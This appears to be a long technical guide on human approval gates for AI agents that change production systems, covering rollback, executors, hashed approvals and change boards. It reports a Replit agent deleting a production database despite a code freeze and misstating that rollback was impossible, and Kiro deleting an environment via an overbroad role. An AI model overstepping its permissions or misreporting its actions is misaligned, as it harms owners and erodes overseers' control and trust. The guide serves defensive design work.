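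Other changes can't be tried on a few customers first. All customers share the orders table, so the shop can't drop one of its columns for only 1% of them. Instead, it can make the change in two steps, first renaming the column, which is easy to reverse, and dropping it later.

Automatic rollback reverses a change without waiting for a person when a measurement crosses a limit. For changes to agents, AWS makes automatic rollback the default when quality falls below a threshold, and keeps manual rollback for unusual cases. Automatic rollback works well for settings and software versions because the previous setting or version is ready to use.

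Automatic rollback works badly when the trigger measures the wrong thing. If the rename broke the finance report, order errors would stay normal, so the rename's trigger looks for failed queries instead. Percentages can also mislead when traffic is low. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour at night, one declined order in an hour is a 2% failure rate, far above a 0.1% limit, so the trigger should also require a minimum number of failures.

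A false alarm does little harm if it only reverses a rename, but an automatic full restore triggered by a brief network fault could erase thousands of genuine orders. Software can safely start building a side copy on its own, but a person should decide what to copy back.

Whatever starts the rollback should also stop the agent. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. An agent still trying to remove unused columns may also see a column's old name reappear and ask to rename the column again.

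### When no rollback path exists

By default, the gate should refuse any action with no rollback path and send the reason to the person who launched the agent. If a path exists but nobody has tested it recently, the team should spend the hour or so it takes to test it rather than ask someone senior to accept the uncertainty.

An action that can't be undone can often be redesigned so that it can. An agent that needs to send 50,000 emails can place them in a queue that a person can cancel for the next half hour, then send the first 100 and wait for complaints before sending the rest. Instead of deleting files, it can move them to a folder that another system empties after a delay. The delay has to be longer than the organisation would need to notice the mistake, so 48 hours is enough for a missing production database but too short for a missing quarterly report.

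Some actions can't be undone, either by nature or by design. A bank can't always recall a payment that has to go out today, and a shop that has to erase a former customer's personal data can't keep a spare copy. These actions need approval from someone who can accept the loss on behalf of the business, which a more senior engineer may not have the authority to do. The request should state what the organisation can't recover, why it can't redesign the action and how it would compensate anyone harmed by a mistake. It also needs stronger evidence than usual that the agent has chosen the right records, because the approver may not be able to correct the choice later.

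## Making the agent wait and tying approval to one action

In the invented example, a column rename replaced the column drop. The rename can be rolled back in two seconds, so the request can go to the database owner. The owner's decision matters only if the agent can't run the command before the owner decides, and if the command that runs afterwards is the one the owner read.

### Telling the agent to ask first

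The easiest way to try to make an agent wait is to tell it to, but it may not obey. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, relied on instructions in July 2025 during what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had clear directives to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the production database anyway. In posts on X that The Stack quotes, Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders".

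OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand, after the agent wrongly told him a rollback would not work. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can generate a plausible reason for almost anything.

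Lemkin's instructions were text that the model processed with the rest of the task. Such text usually influences what a model does next, but no other software enforced these instructions, and the agent kept the same access to the database during the freeze. If Lemkin had been able to remove the agent's permission to write to production, the deletion would have failed whatever the model produced. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a refusal while the action remains possible, from a gate that controls execution. An instruction in an agent's memory is neither, because it cannot stop anything on its own.

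Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Tom's Hardware quotes his announcement that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from production ones to prevent such deletions "categorically". This is a much stronger remedy than a better-worded instruction, because an agent working in development cannot reach the live data. Masad also announced a planning-only mode, which is a real control only if the software removes the agent's tools for making changes rather than instructing the model not to use them.

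Instructions to ask first are still worth writing, because an agent that usually follows them will send fewer requests that the gate has to refuse, and it can explain to its user why it is waiting. But an organisation should choose its controls assuming that the agent will sometimes ignore its instructions.

### Separating the proposal from the execution

In the invented shop, the request to rename `old_voucher_code` passes through four separate hands:

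1. **The agent proposes.** It sends the command to an approval service. Its own credential can read the structure of the orders database but can't change it.
2. **The approval service holds.** It stores the request, applies the policy and collects the evidence. It has no database credential that could run the command.
3. **The database owner decides.** The owner logs in, reads the evidence pack and approves, and the service signs a record of that approval.
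4. **The executor acts.** This is a small program with no AI model in it. It checks the signed approval, obtains a credential that works for five minutes, runs the approved command and reports the result.

The credential is created only after an approval and expires quickly, which limits the damage if someone steals it. The agent never sees it, so it can't keep a copy or leave one in a log.

Podala Narasimha describes a similar arrangement for Kubernetes. The agent has no network route to the interface that controls the cluster. A gateway suspends any call that needs approval, and separate tool servers hold the credentials. The cluster then applies its own rules to each change, so it can block a forbidden one even if somebody bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential. Podala Narasimha gives no measurements of how well this works, but the second check is sensible because any single gate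 can be misconfigured. Microsoft also places a separate decision service between agents and tools, and "require approval" is one of its possible decisions.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a gate closer to the agent. The system scans the code an agent has just written for calls to sensitive tools and pauses before running them. The pause happens only if the scanner recognises the call. Administrators can also configure the system to approve automatically, in which case the log records a pause even though no person made a decision.

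A guide from Anthropic for its coding agent, Claude Code, uses hooks, which are scripts that run before the agent acts and can allow the action, ask the user or block it. In the guide's example, an insurer releases software to three environments. The hook allows releases to the development environment and asks the person running the session about releases to staging. For production, it checks the change system for a ticket that the release manager has approved for that exact version, and blocks the release if there isn't one. The staging prompt wouldn't provide segregation of duties, because the person who answers it also launched the agent. The production check can provide it if the agent can't write to the ticket records.

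Anthropic acknowledges that because such a hook runs on the engineer's machine, anyone who controls the machine may be able to influence the result. The guide therefore recommends that the production deployment server check the ticket too. Central settings that individual engineers can't switch off also help, but the server check matters more for restricted actions.

A separate executor can obtain credentials for every system it changes, so it is an attractive target, and a fault in it could affect all of them. The shop should keep it small, let it run only a short list of operations, and put it somewhere the agent can't reach. The executor also takes time to build, which is hard to justify for an agent that only edits test data.

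### Kiro and the role that allowed too much

In December 2025, an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarises. The tool had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro's default setting was to ask for approval before acting, but a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let it resolve the issue without human intervention.

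Amazon disputed this account in a public statement, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected.

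The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon is right that a role with too many permissions is dangerous whoever uses it, but an agent trying one possible fix after another can soon come across extra permissions that an engineer might never use. It is unclear from either account whether Kiro asked before it deleted the environment. If it did, the question probably went to the engineer who was using it, who might well have agreed. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether or not Kiro asked.

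Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Reviewing access is also weaker than reviewing an action, because a colleague can approve an engineer's access to production for an afternoon without anyone having to check the commands the engineer's agent then runs.

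### Binding the approval to one action

An approval that records only "the owner agreed to the rename" could also cover a different rename. Podala Narasimha's gateway therefore ties each approval to a cryptographic hash of the tool and its arguments. This short code changes if anyone edits the request, and with a modern hash function nobody can practically construct a second request with the same code.

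In the invented shop, an approval that covers only the tool and arguments isn't enough, because the same command could run against another database or after someone has changed the table. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also ties an approval to the current state of the task. In its example, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and then someone adds the vendor to a blocklist. The approval no longer counts, even though the command hasn't changed.

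For the invented rename, the digest covers the first four rows of this table. The approval service then signs the whole record:

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Tool | `change_schema` |
| Arguments | Table `orders`; rename `old_voucher_code` to `retired_voucher_code` |
| Target | Production database `shop-main` |
| Current state | Schema version 57; application release 811 |
| Digest of the rows above | `4c91…` |
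| Approver | The database owner's user name |
| Valid | 8 October 2026, 10:05 to 10:35 UTC |
| Approval identifier | `ap-3391`, for one use |

The schema version is a number that goes up whenever someone changes the database's structure. The signature is necessary because the agent could compute the digest itself, but it doesn't have the key to sign an approval.

Just before it runs anything, the executor reads the target and the current state from the live systems, computes the digest again and compares it with the signed one. These are the results for six invented attempts:

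| What reaches the executor | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approved request at 10:08 | `4c91…` | Runs |
| The same request, but for the table `orders_archive` | `b07e…` | Refused: different action |
| The same request after the schema has moved to version 58 | `e2d5…` | Refused: different state |
| The approved request with the approver's name changed | `4c91…` | Refused: signature doesn't match |
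| The approved request, unused until 10:40 | `4c91…` | Refused: approval expired |
| The approved request, sent again after it has run | `e2d5…` | Refused: approval already used |

The gate refuses the unchanged command at version 58 because the evidence pack's statement that no view or stored procedure uses the column was about version 57. Another engineer could have added a view at 10:07 that reads the voucher codes, so the gate has to check the dependencies and request the owner's approval again.

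The parts of the state that an approval is tied to need to be chosen carefully. At 4,000 orders a day, the invented shop adds a row to the table about every 22 seconds, so an approval tied to the exact number of rows would usually be void almost as soon as the owner gave it. The schema version matters much more to a rename than the number of rows, which hardly matters at all. But if the version covers the whole database, a change to an unrelated table will also void the approval. The shop could avoid that with a separate version number for each table, though it might then miss a new view elsewhere that depends on `orders`. For a rare change to an important table, it is better to use the database-wide version and accept a few unnecessary refusals than to miss a dependency.

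The software should also put each request into a standard form before computing the digest. Otherwise, an extra space in the command would void the approval even though the database treats both versions the same. *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, ties each permit to the operation and its typed arguments in a fixed order, and rejects a call if any of them differs.

European payment rules provide a precedent. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates the code. The rules also protect the information displayed to the payer, and an approval gate needs the same protection. If the owner's screen shows one command and the digest covers another, the signature is valid but the owner never agreed to what it authorises.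 The approval service should therefore produce the screen from the same data it hashes.

The payment rules also let one code cover a batch, as long as it is specific to the total amount and the payees. One approval could likewise let an agent delete a fixed list of 200 named files. "All old files in this folder" would be too loose, because someone could add a file after the approval.

An approval should also specify what kind of decision it is. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires each approval to include the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version of the item, its hash and the time. In the invented shop, the finance team's confirmation that no report needs the column is useful, but the executor must not accept it as the owner's approval of the rename, even if both refer to the same request.

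### One use, including when something fails

An approval for a £500 refund could authorise ten such refunds unless it is limited to one use. The executor has to mark the approval as used before it acts, because otherwise two copies of the executor could both find the approval unused and both send the refund.

Marking the approval as used before acting creates a different problem. If the executor sends the refund request to a bank and then crashes, the approval is used, but nobody knows whether the customer got the money. In EffectMatch, the system Zhang and colleagues built, the approval stays used after a crash, and a retry needs new authority. *Agenra* likewise counts a permit as used even if the tool fails. As a result, a person sometimes gets the same request twice, but that is better than paying a customer twice. Before approving a second attempt, the person should check with the bank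 whether the first one succeeded.

Limiting the approval to a single attempt is inconvenient for the rename, which may time out while waiting for a long query to finish. The database then confirms that nothing changed, so a retry is safe. The shop can write retries into the request, so that the owner approves up to ten attempts within the 30 minutes, ending with the first success. The executor may try again only after a confirmed failure. If the connection drops and the outcome is unclear, it has to stop and check whether the rename went through.

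The owner's advance approval of the rollback, `rb-113`, needs its own conditions. It requires that `retired_voucher_code` exists and `old_voucher_code` doesn't, rather than requiring schema version 57, because the rename changes the version. It also has to stay valid for much longer than 30 minutes, since the finance report won't fail until 27 October. The shop sets it to expire on 16 January 2027, the earliest date the column can be dropped. Such a long approval would be unwise for most actions, but this one can be used only once, and only to restore the original name.

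### When nobody answers

One time limit sets how long a held request may wait for a decision, and another sets how long an approval lasts. In the invented shop, a request and its evidence expire after 24 hours, and an approval of a rename lasts 30 minutes. If the approval also lasted 24 hours, the command could run overnight, when the owner had gone home.

The agent shouldn't hold anything open while it waits. A database lock that lasted until the owner got back from lunch would stop the shop from taking orders. The agent can save its progress and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or it can stop. The approval service keeps the request either way.

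Many agents run unattended, for example on a nightly schedule, with nobody available to answer a question. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code denies the call if a hook asks for confirmation in such a run. This is the safe default, but the organisation then has to arrange approval another way. In the guide's example, a pipeline may release code from the main branch to staging without asking, because a person has already approved the merge. For production, the refusal includes instructions for opening a change ticket, and the agent can try again once the release manager has approved the ticket.

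In the shop's design, by contrast, the executor runs the command as soon as the owner approves, whether or not the agent is still running. That makes overnight requests easier to handle. However, the agent may change its plan before the owner approves, so it needs a way to withdraw a request. Withdrawing one shouldn't require approval, since it only prevents a change.

If the request expires, the agent should receive a clear refusal with the reason. A vague error message is likely to make the agent try a workaround, such as copying the column to a new table and emptying the old one. The policy should catch the workaround as a new request, but a clear refusal makes the agent less likely to try it.

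### Checking the state just before execution

Even a 30-minute approval leaves time for something to change between the check and the action. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in AI agents, which often read something in one step and act on it in a later one as if it were unchanged. An attacker can exploit the delay, and a colleague's ordinary update can do the same damage.

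Changes to the agent itself help only a little. *Mind the Gap* combined prompt rewriting, state monitoring and tool merging, so that fewer steps come between the check and the action. This reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Most of the problem remained, so the final check belongs in the executor.

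The check also has to prevent further changes while the command runs. For the invented rename, a PostgreSQL database can do everything in one transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or all don't:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '3s';
LOCK TABLE orders IN ACCESS EXCLUSIVE MODE;
-- Executor checks the digest against the live schema
ALTER TABLE orders
RENAME COLUMN old_voucher_code TO retired_voucher_code;
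-- Executor checks that only this name has changed
COMMIT;
```

The lock prevents anyone else from changing the table between the first check and the end of the transaction. If it isn't available within three seconds, the attempt fails and nothing changes. If either check fails, the executor cancels the transaction. All other queries on the table wait until the transaction ends, so the checks have to be automatic and take a fraction of a second.

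The second check exists because a command can do more than its text suggests. A database trigger is a stored rule that makes further changes when something happens to a table. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the command is exactly the approved one and reports success, but a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction, lists the resulting changes, and commits only if the list matches the result the application approved.

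The researchers tested this on three public database tasks by making triggers add a row, omit a row or alter a value. A rule that examined only the command accepted all 27 faulty runs, while EffectMatch rejected them and accepted the nine correct runs. On 12 business tasks, such as cancelling part of an order, EffectMatch rejected all 117 faulty results. A conventional workflow that undoes changes only when a tool reports an error accepted all 117.

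The researchers planted these faults and, for these tasks, wrote down the correct result by hand in advance. A company would have to write down the correct result for each class of action, which is easy for a rename but hard for "tidy up the customer records". If someone approved the wrong result, the system would not catch the mistake, because it only compares what happened with what that person approved.

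Often, a change can't be held for inspection when another company's system carries it out. For example, a payment service may offer no way to inspect a prepared payment before releasing it. In such cases, EffectMatch restricts the request before sending it and checks the result afterwards. If the result is wrong or uncertain, EffectMatch stops later steps that depend on it, but can't take the payment back.

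### Testing the gate

A team can test whether a gate works by refusing a request and checking that nothing changes. In the invented shop, a tester asks the agent to rename a column in a copy of the orders database, and an approver refuses. The tester then compares the table's columns with a list made beforehand. Checking the gate's log isn't enough, because the log can record a refusal even if the command ran by another route.

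Jarmak recommends running this test in a contained environment, since a failure means the forbidden action has gone through. The test database should contain no real customer data, and the test credentials should not work in production. The rules, software versions and agent's permissions should still match production as closely as possible. A gate that works with a narrow test role proves little if the production role is broader, as the Kiro interruption suggests.

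Refusal is only the first case. Jarmak also lists changed requests, timeouts, expired approvals, missing components and attempts to reach the same result by another path. For the invented shop, the tests could be:

| Test on the copy | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The approver refuses the rename | The columns stay the same |
| Nobody answers for 24 hours | The request expires and the columns stay the same |
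| The approver agrees, then the tester changes the table name | The executor refuses |
| The approver agrees, then another engineer changes the schema | The executor refuses |
| Two copies of the executor receive the same approval | The rename runs once |
| The policy engine or approval service is down | Nothing runs |
| The agent's own credential tries the rename directly | The database refuses |
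| The approver agrees and nothing else changes | The rename runs |

The last test is easy to forget, but a gate that blocked everything would pass all the others except the fifth. Engineers would soon look for a way around such a gate.

The tests with missing components matter because software gates tend to "fail open", letting actions through when part of the gate breaks. Jarmak found this in two of her own systems. In one, missing components let scripts bypass an approval queue meant to reserve certain decisions for people. In the other, a missing program disabled a check that should have required a reproducible fault before anyone changed the code. These are one engineer's cases, so they can't show how common the problem is, but nothing about them is unusual, and a policy document would have described both gates as working. Anthropic's example hook avoids this fault with a setting that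 blocks the release if the script can't start or takes too long.

Testers should also practise stopping the agent altogether. Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts it down and ends its sessions. In the invented shop, that action must also cancel every approval the executor hasn't used yet, because the executor works even when the agent is off.

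A gate that passed its tests in October can fail in November because someone gave the agent a new tool or widened a role to fix an urgent problem. The shop should repeat the tests whenever permissions, tools or the gate's own software change, and otherwise on a schedule. Between full tests, it can run one small check in production by requesting a change to an empty table kept only for this purpose and then refusing the request. If the table changes anyway, the shop should suspend the agent's access until someone finds out why.

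## What to send to the change advisory board

A committee can't keep up with a gate that handles one request at a time. If an organisation's agents make 30 restricted requests each working day, a change advisory board that meets for one hour a week has 150 requests to decide, or 24 seconds for each. At five minutes per request, the meeting would last twelve and a half hours and use 100 hours of staff time for a board of eight. Meeting for an hour every working day would still allow only two minutes per request.

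Batch approval also conflicts with the controls on individual actions. In the invented shop, evidence expires after 24 hours, so only about 30 of the 150 evidence packs would still be valid when the board met. Each approval of a schema change applies to only one schema version. If the board approved ten schema changes at once, the first to run would raise the version number and void the other nine approvals.

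The same problem arises with human teams that release software continuously. The DORA research programme's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* describes approving each of their changes as impossible in practice. It still gives the board a role in helping teams coordinate, improving their processes and making decisions that trade speed against business risk.

### What the board can decide in an hour

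An hour is enough for decisions that each cover many actions. The invented shop's board could use this agenda:

| Minutes | Item | What the board decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Action types proposed as standard changes | Whether agents may take them without individual approval, and within what limits |
| 10 | Calendar for the next four weeks | When to freeze changes, and which of two conflicting changes goes first |
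| 20 | One exceptional change | Whether to go ahead, and when |
| 5 | Recent emergency changes | Whether the emergency rules need changing |
| 15 | Failures and refusals | What to fix, and who will fix it |

The first item saves the most work. If 12 of the 30 daily requests are restarts of the same service and each check takes 15 minutes, making that restart a standard change saves approvers three hours a day.

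The board can also set limits that apply no matter who approves a change. For example, the DORA research programme describes an automated check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold, even after a colleague has reviewed it. It makes sense for the board to choose the threshold, because the choice affects several teams' budgets.

A named approver will find it hard to judge the timing of a change alone. The database owner may not know that the warehouse team plans to test a new stock system on the same afternoon as a column rename. Software can detect that two changes affect the same table on the same day, but which team should wait is a business decision.

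A freeze that exists only in the minutes won't stop an agent. Suppose the board bans column drops from 20 to 30 November, around the shop's biggest sale. The policy's maintainer can write:

```rego
outside_freeze if input.date < "2026-11-20"
outside_freeze if input.date > "2026-11-30"
```

The maintainer then adds `outside_freeze` as a fourth condition of rule DB-7. During the freeze the condition fails, so the policy forbids the drop. Any freeze should exempt rollbacks, because otherwise the shop couldn't reverse a change it made on 19 November.

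An exceptional change deserves a full discussion by the board. If the shop wanted to move its orders table to another database just before the sale, the board would need to hear what the shop would gain, what an outage would cost and whether the move could wait until December. If the board agrees, the named approver still approves each command on the day, because the system may have changed since the meeting.

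Trilogy AI's *Change Control at Ludicrous Speed*, a post by a former network engineer and enterprise architect, recommends that an AI model prepare a brief for board members to read beforehand, so they can discuss the design instead of filling in forms. This can save time if the brief links to the evidence and doesn't replace it. The post also warns that adding AI to the old meeting schedule improves the paperwork but leaves the same bottlenecks. It proposes letting ordinary changes go ahead if nobody objects within 24 to 48 hours. That rule is unsuitable for restricted actions, which should expire if nobody answers.

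The board should review refusals as well as failures. If the database owner refused six renames because finance hadn't replied, the gate could hold such requests until finance answers, then send them to the owner. Each fix needs someone responsible for finishing it. The DORA research programme found that organisations that acted on lessons from their disaster recovery exercises were 1.4 times more likely to be in its best-performing group.

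### When an action type can become a standard change

Standard changes usually have to be low-risk. A record of past runs is evidence of low risk, but weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose an action fails with an unknown probability *p* each time. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

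(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For an action that agents take ten times a week, the results are:

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be up to | Failures a year at that rate | Time to collect the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 52 | 3 weeks |
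| 60 | 5% | 26 | 6 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 5 | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every two years | Nearly 6 years |

The board should first decide how many failed restarts a year it would tolerate. If it would tolerate five, it needs to see 300 clean runs. Sixty clean runs would not rule out a failure every two weeks.

The bound means that an action with a higher failure rate would produce such a long clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the action has a 95% chance of being safe. A board that considers many action types will therefore sometimes be misled by a clean record. If it tested 40 types that each failed 5% of the time, about two would complete 60 runs without a failure by luck.

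The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future runs. Sixty restarts of an idle service in one afternoon reveal little about a restart on a busy evening, and runs in a test environment don't count towards a bound for production.

It also assumes that someone notices every failure. The column rename in the invented example would look successful after an hour but break the finance report 19 days later. A run should count as clean only after any harm has had time to appear. For changes that could affect a quarterly report, that takes more than 90 days.

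Counting only approved runs can understate the failure rate, because approvers refuse some bad requests before they run. Once the action becomes a standard change, nobody will refuse such requests. The board should therefore count each request that an approver rightly refused as a failure. If 60 approved runs were clean but approvers refused three dangerous requests, the record is three failures in 63, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 12%, not 5%.

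The board also has to decide in advance when the count starts. An action that fails 5% of the time takes about 410 attempts on average to produce 60 clean runs in a row, so anyone who searches a long history for such a stretch will probably find one. For the same reason, a failure shouldn't automatically reset the count. If the team has changed the procedure to remove the cause, a new count is fair because it measures a new procedure. Otherwise the failure stays in the record, and the team needs about 475 runs with only that one failure to bring the bound down to 1%.

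A new model version resets the count because the earlier runs came from a different agent. The new model may restart different services, or restart them at different times, even if it performs better on average. A substantial change to the agent's instructions or tools also resets the count.

This can make promotion impossible. If the organisation changes models every 13 weeks and the agent acts ten times a week, the count never exceeds 130, and the bound never falls below about 2.3%. The organisation can keep each model version in use for longer, or leave less to the model. If the agent can only start a fixed restart script for a named service, the script's record still counts after a model change, and the new count only has to cover the agent's choice of when to run it. The team can test that choice on recorded incidents before the new version goes live, though these tests show only what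 the agent would request, not what would happen in production.

The bound also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for restarts but not for payments to suppliers. In the invented shop, column drops are a poor candidate because they destroy data and, at one drop a month, the shop would need five years to collect 60 runs. The board leaves them in the approve class. Restarting the shop's search service is a better candidate, because agents do it often and a failed restart is easy to notice and repair.

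Promotion should come with an expiry date and limits, such as one named service and no more than three restarts an hour. The policy should return the action to the approve class, without waiting for the next meeting, after a failure or a model change.

### Emergency changes

The board can't meet during most emergencies, so it has to set the rules for them beforehand. In its guidance on change approval, the DORA research programme recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too. An approval gate can come close to this because an on-call engineer can answer a request within minutes. The emergency path then needs less evidence and a quicker choice of approver, but it can still require approval.

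In Trilogy AI's post, the author describes convening an emergency board for an urgent change. Most members were ready to approve it, but one, who didn't understand the technical approach and didn't want to be accountable, blocked it. The board later approved the change, and it worked. The account comes from the person whose request the board delayed, and one success is little evidence of how risky the change was. Still, the story is a good argument against requiring every member to agree, and one competent approver with a deputy is quicker.

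The post suggests that an AI system's independent agreement would have reassured the reluctant member. That would be poor reassurance if an agent made the request and a similar model assessed it, because both could make the same mistake.

The invented shop's board sets this path for agents:

1. **Declare:** an on-call engineer declares an emergency because customers can't order, pay or log in, or because an attack is under way. An agent can't declare one, and a missed deadline doesn't count.
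2. **Restrict:** the policy opens a short list of reversible actions, such as restarting a service, returning to the previous software version or moving traffic to other servers.
3. **Approve:** an on-call engineer who didn't launch the agent approves each action after seeing the exact command, its target and its rollback path.
4. **End:** the emergency rules expire when the engineer closes the incident, or after four hours unless someone renews them.
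5. **Review:** the system's owner examines every action on the next working day and reports to the board.

The first step prevents an agent from using the emergency path to get around a refusal. The fourth prevents an exception from becoming permanent when no one follows up after the incident.

The later review should establish whether the emergency was real, whether the approver had enough evidence and whether any temporary change is still in place. If an agent doubled the number of servers during a traffic surge, someone has to decide whether to remove the extra ones. The reviewer should also compare the live system's logs with the approval records, because a change that bypassed the gate will appear only in the logs.

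The board should watch the totals, but it doesn't need to repeat each review. If three of 150 weekly requests use the emergency path, the path is probably working as intended. If 20 do, the normal path may be too slow, or people may have learned to call their requests urgent.

### The 2019 survey of change approval

The best-known evidence on approval boards comes from the DORA research programme's 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people, about half of them in North America and 38% in the technology industry. The researchers asked how often each respondent's organisation released software, how long a change took to reach production, how long recovery from an incident took and what share of changes failed. They used the answers to sort respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers. The low performers, 12% of the total, typically released software between once a month and once every six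 months.

The DORA research programme's *Survey Questions* includes two statements used to measure formal approval. Respondents said how far they agreed that, in their organisation, an external body, such as a board or a manager, must approve production changes, and that a senior manager must approve all significant ones.

Respondents whose organisations had this kind of formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence linking more formal approval to lower failure rates. By contrast, respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

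The researchers' explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, and a large batch does more damage when it fails. They report that the data supported this. The same could easily happen with agents. If every request had to wait a week, an engineer might tell the agent to combine 20 small changes into one request, which would be harder to check and reverse.

The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't establish whether formal approval made organisations slow or whether slow, failure-prone organisations added formal approval. The researchers observe that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Large organisations may also have both more boards and more tangled systems, which could explain part of the finding. The researchers found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and they attribute this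 partly to heavy processes and partly to tightly connected software.

The failure rates are also rough, because respondents estimated their own and chose from wide bands. The lowest band was 0% to 15%, so a respondent whose approval board cut failures from 14% to 2% would give the same answer. The lack of evidence for fewer failures therefore doesn't show that boards prevent none. The questions also grouped boards with managers, so the results can't separate the effect of a weekly committee from that of a single senior approver.

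The respondents were not a random sample either. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is probably limited to organisations that already know about DevOps (development and operations teams working closely together). The statistical link between change approval and delivery performance was also weaker than most others in the model. It was significant at the 5% level, while most were significant at the 0.1% level.

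Later evidence adds little. The DORA research programme's guidance on change approval still relies on the 2019 survey. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that 58% of organisations with the most developed DevOps practices used a ticketing system for self-service, compared with 42% of those with the least developed. Puppet and CircleCI suspect that the difference is due to software that creates and approves change tickets automatically according to policy. That is a guess about a single figure by two companies that sell automation, and it doesn't show that automatic approval leads to fewer failures.

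The 2019 survey covered changes made by people, and agents may fail in different ways. The argument about delay is stronger for agents because they can make more requests. The research programme recommends review by a colleague during development instead, but the case for that may be weaker for the same reason, and it depends on how often reviewers catch a bad action. The survey therefore supports taking individual approvals away from the board, but it can't show that a named approver will do better.

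### The case for boards in regulated firms

Regulated firms have reasons to keep a board despite the survey's findings. They have to prove that an independent person with authority approved each change. The DORA research programme argues that a teammate's review can meet the usual requirement for segregation of duties if the system records who approved what. This may not be enough for a bank in the EU, which needs approval from an independent function. A board with members from other departments can provide that independence.

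A named approver from another department can do the same, and much faster. A better reason to use a standing board is that it can accept a risk on behalf of the many teams that a bank's payment system serves, which no single team can do. The board can also explain its rules to a supervisor.

The researchers found no evidence that industry affected performance, except for an advantage in retail, and concluded that banks and government bodies can perform as well as anyone. But this finding doesn't show whether boards help regulated firms. Only 12% of respondents, or about 120 people, worked in financial services. In one of the report's examples, Mike Garcia, a vice president at the US bank Capital One, describes an obligation to prove how well the bank's systems withstand failure. The bank does this through increasingly demanding failure tests, which a board could require but couldn't replace.

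A regulated firm can therefore have its board approve the rules for each class of action and keep the record, while independent approvers decide individual requests.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Organisations often add approvals after an outage, as Amazon reportedly did in March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account information and prices, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). The Indian Express seems to treat the two incidents as one that happened on 2 March. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week.

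According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector during an outage whose symptoms matched those of 5 March. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

The blog OpenClawAI gives a more detailed but less reliable account of 5 March. It reports that someone deployed a configuration change without using Modeled Change Management, Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving changes. One authorised operator could make a change with a high blast radius, and no automated check tested it first. Orders in North America fell to almost zero for hours, according to the blog.

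Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce systems, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times reported that a briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and the later one omitted the reference to generative AI.

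The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact.

Business Insider reported a different measure. According to NDTV's summary, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 Tier-1 systems, those that directly affect its retail customers. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. The Indian Express quotes Treadwell as calling the measures "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" while Amazon invested in more lasting safeguards.

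Amazon disputed much of the coverage in a public statement:

| Reported claim | Source of the report | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a trend of incidents | Financial Times | One recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
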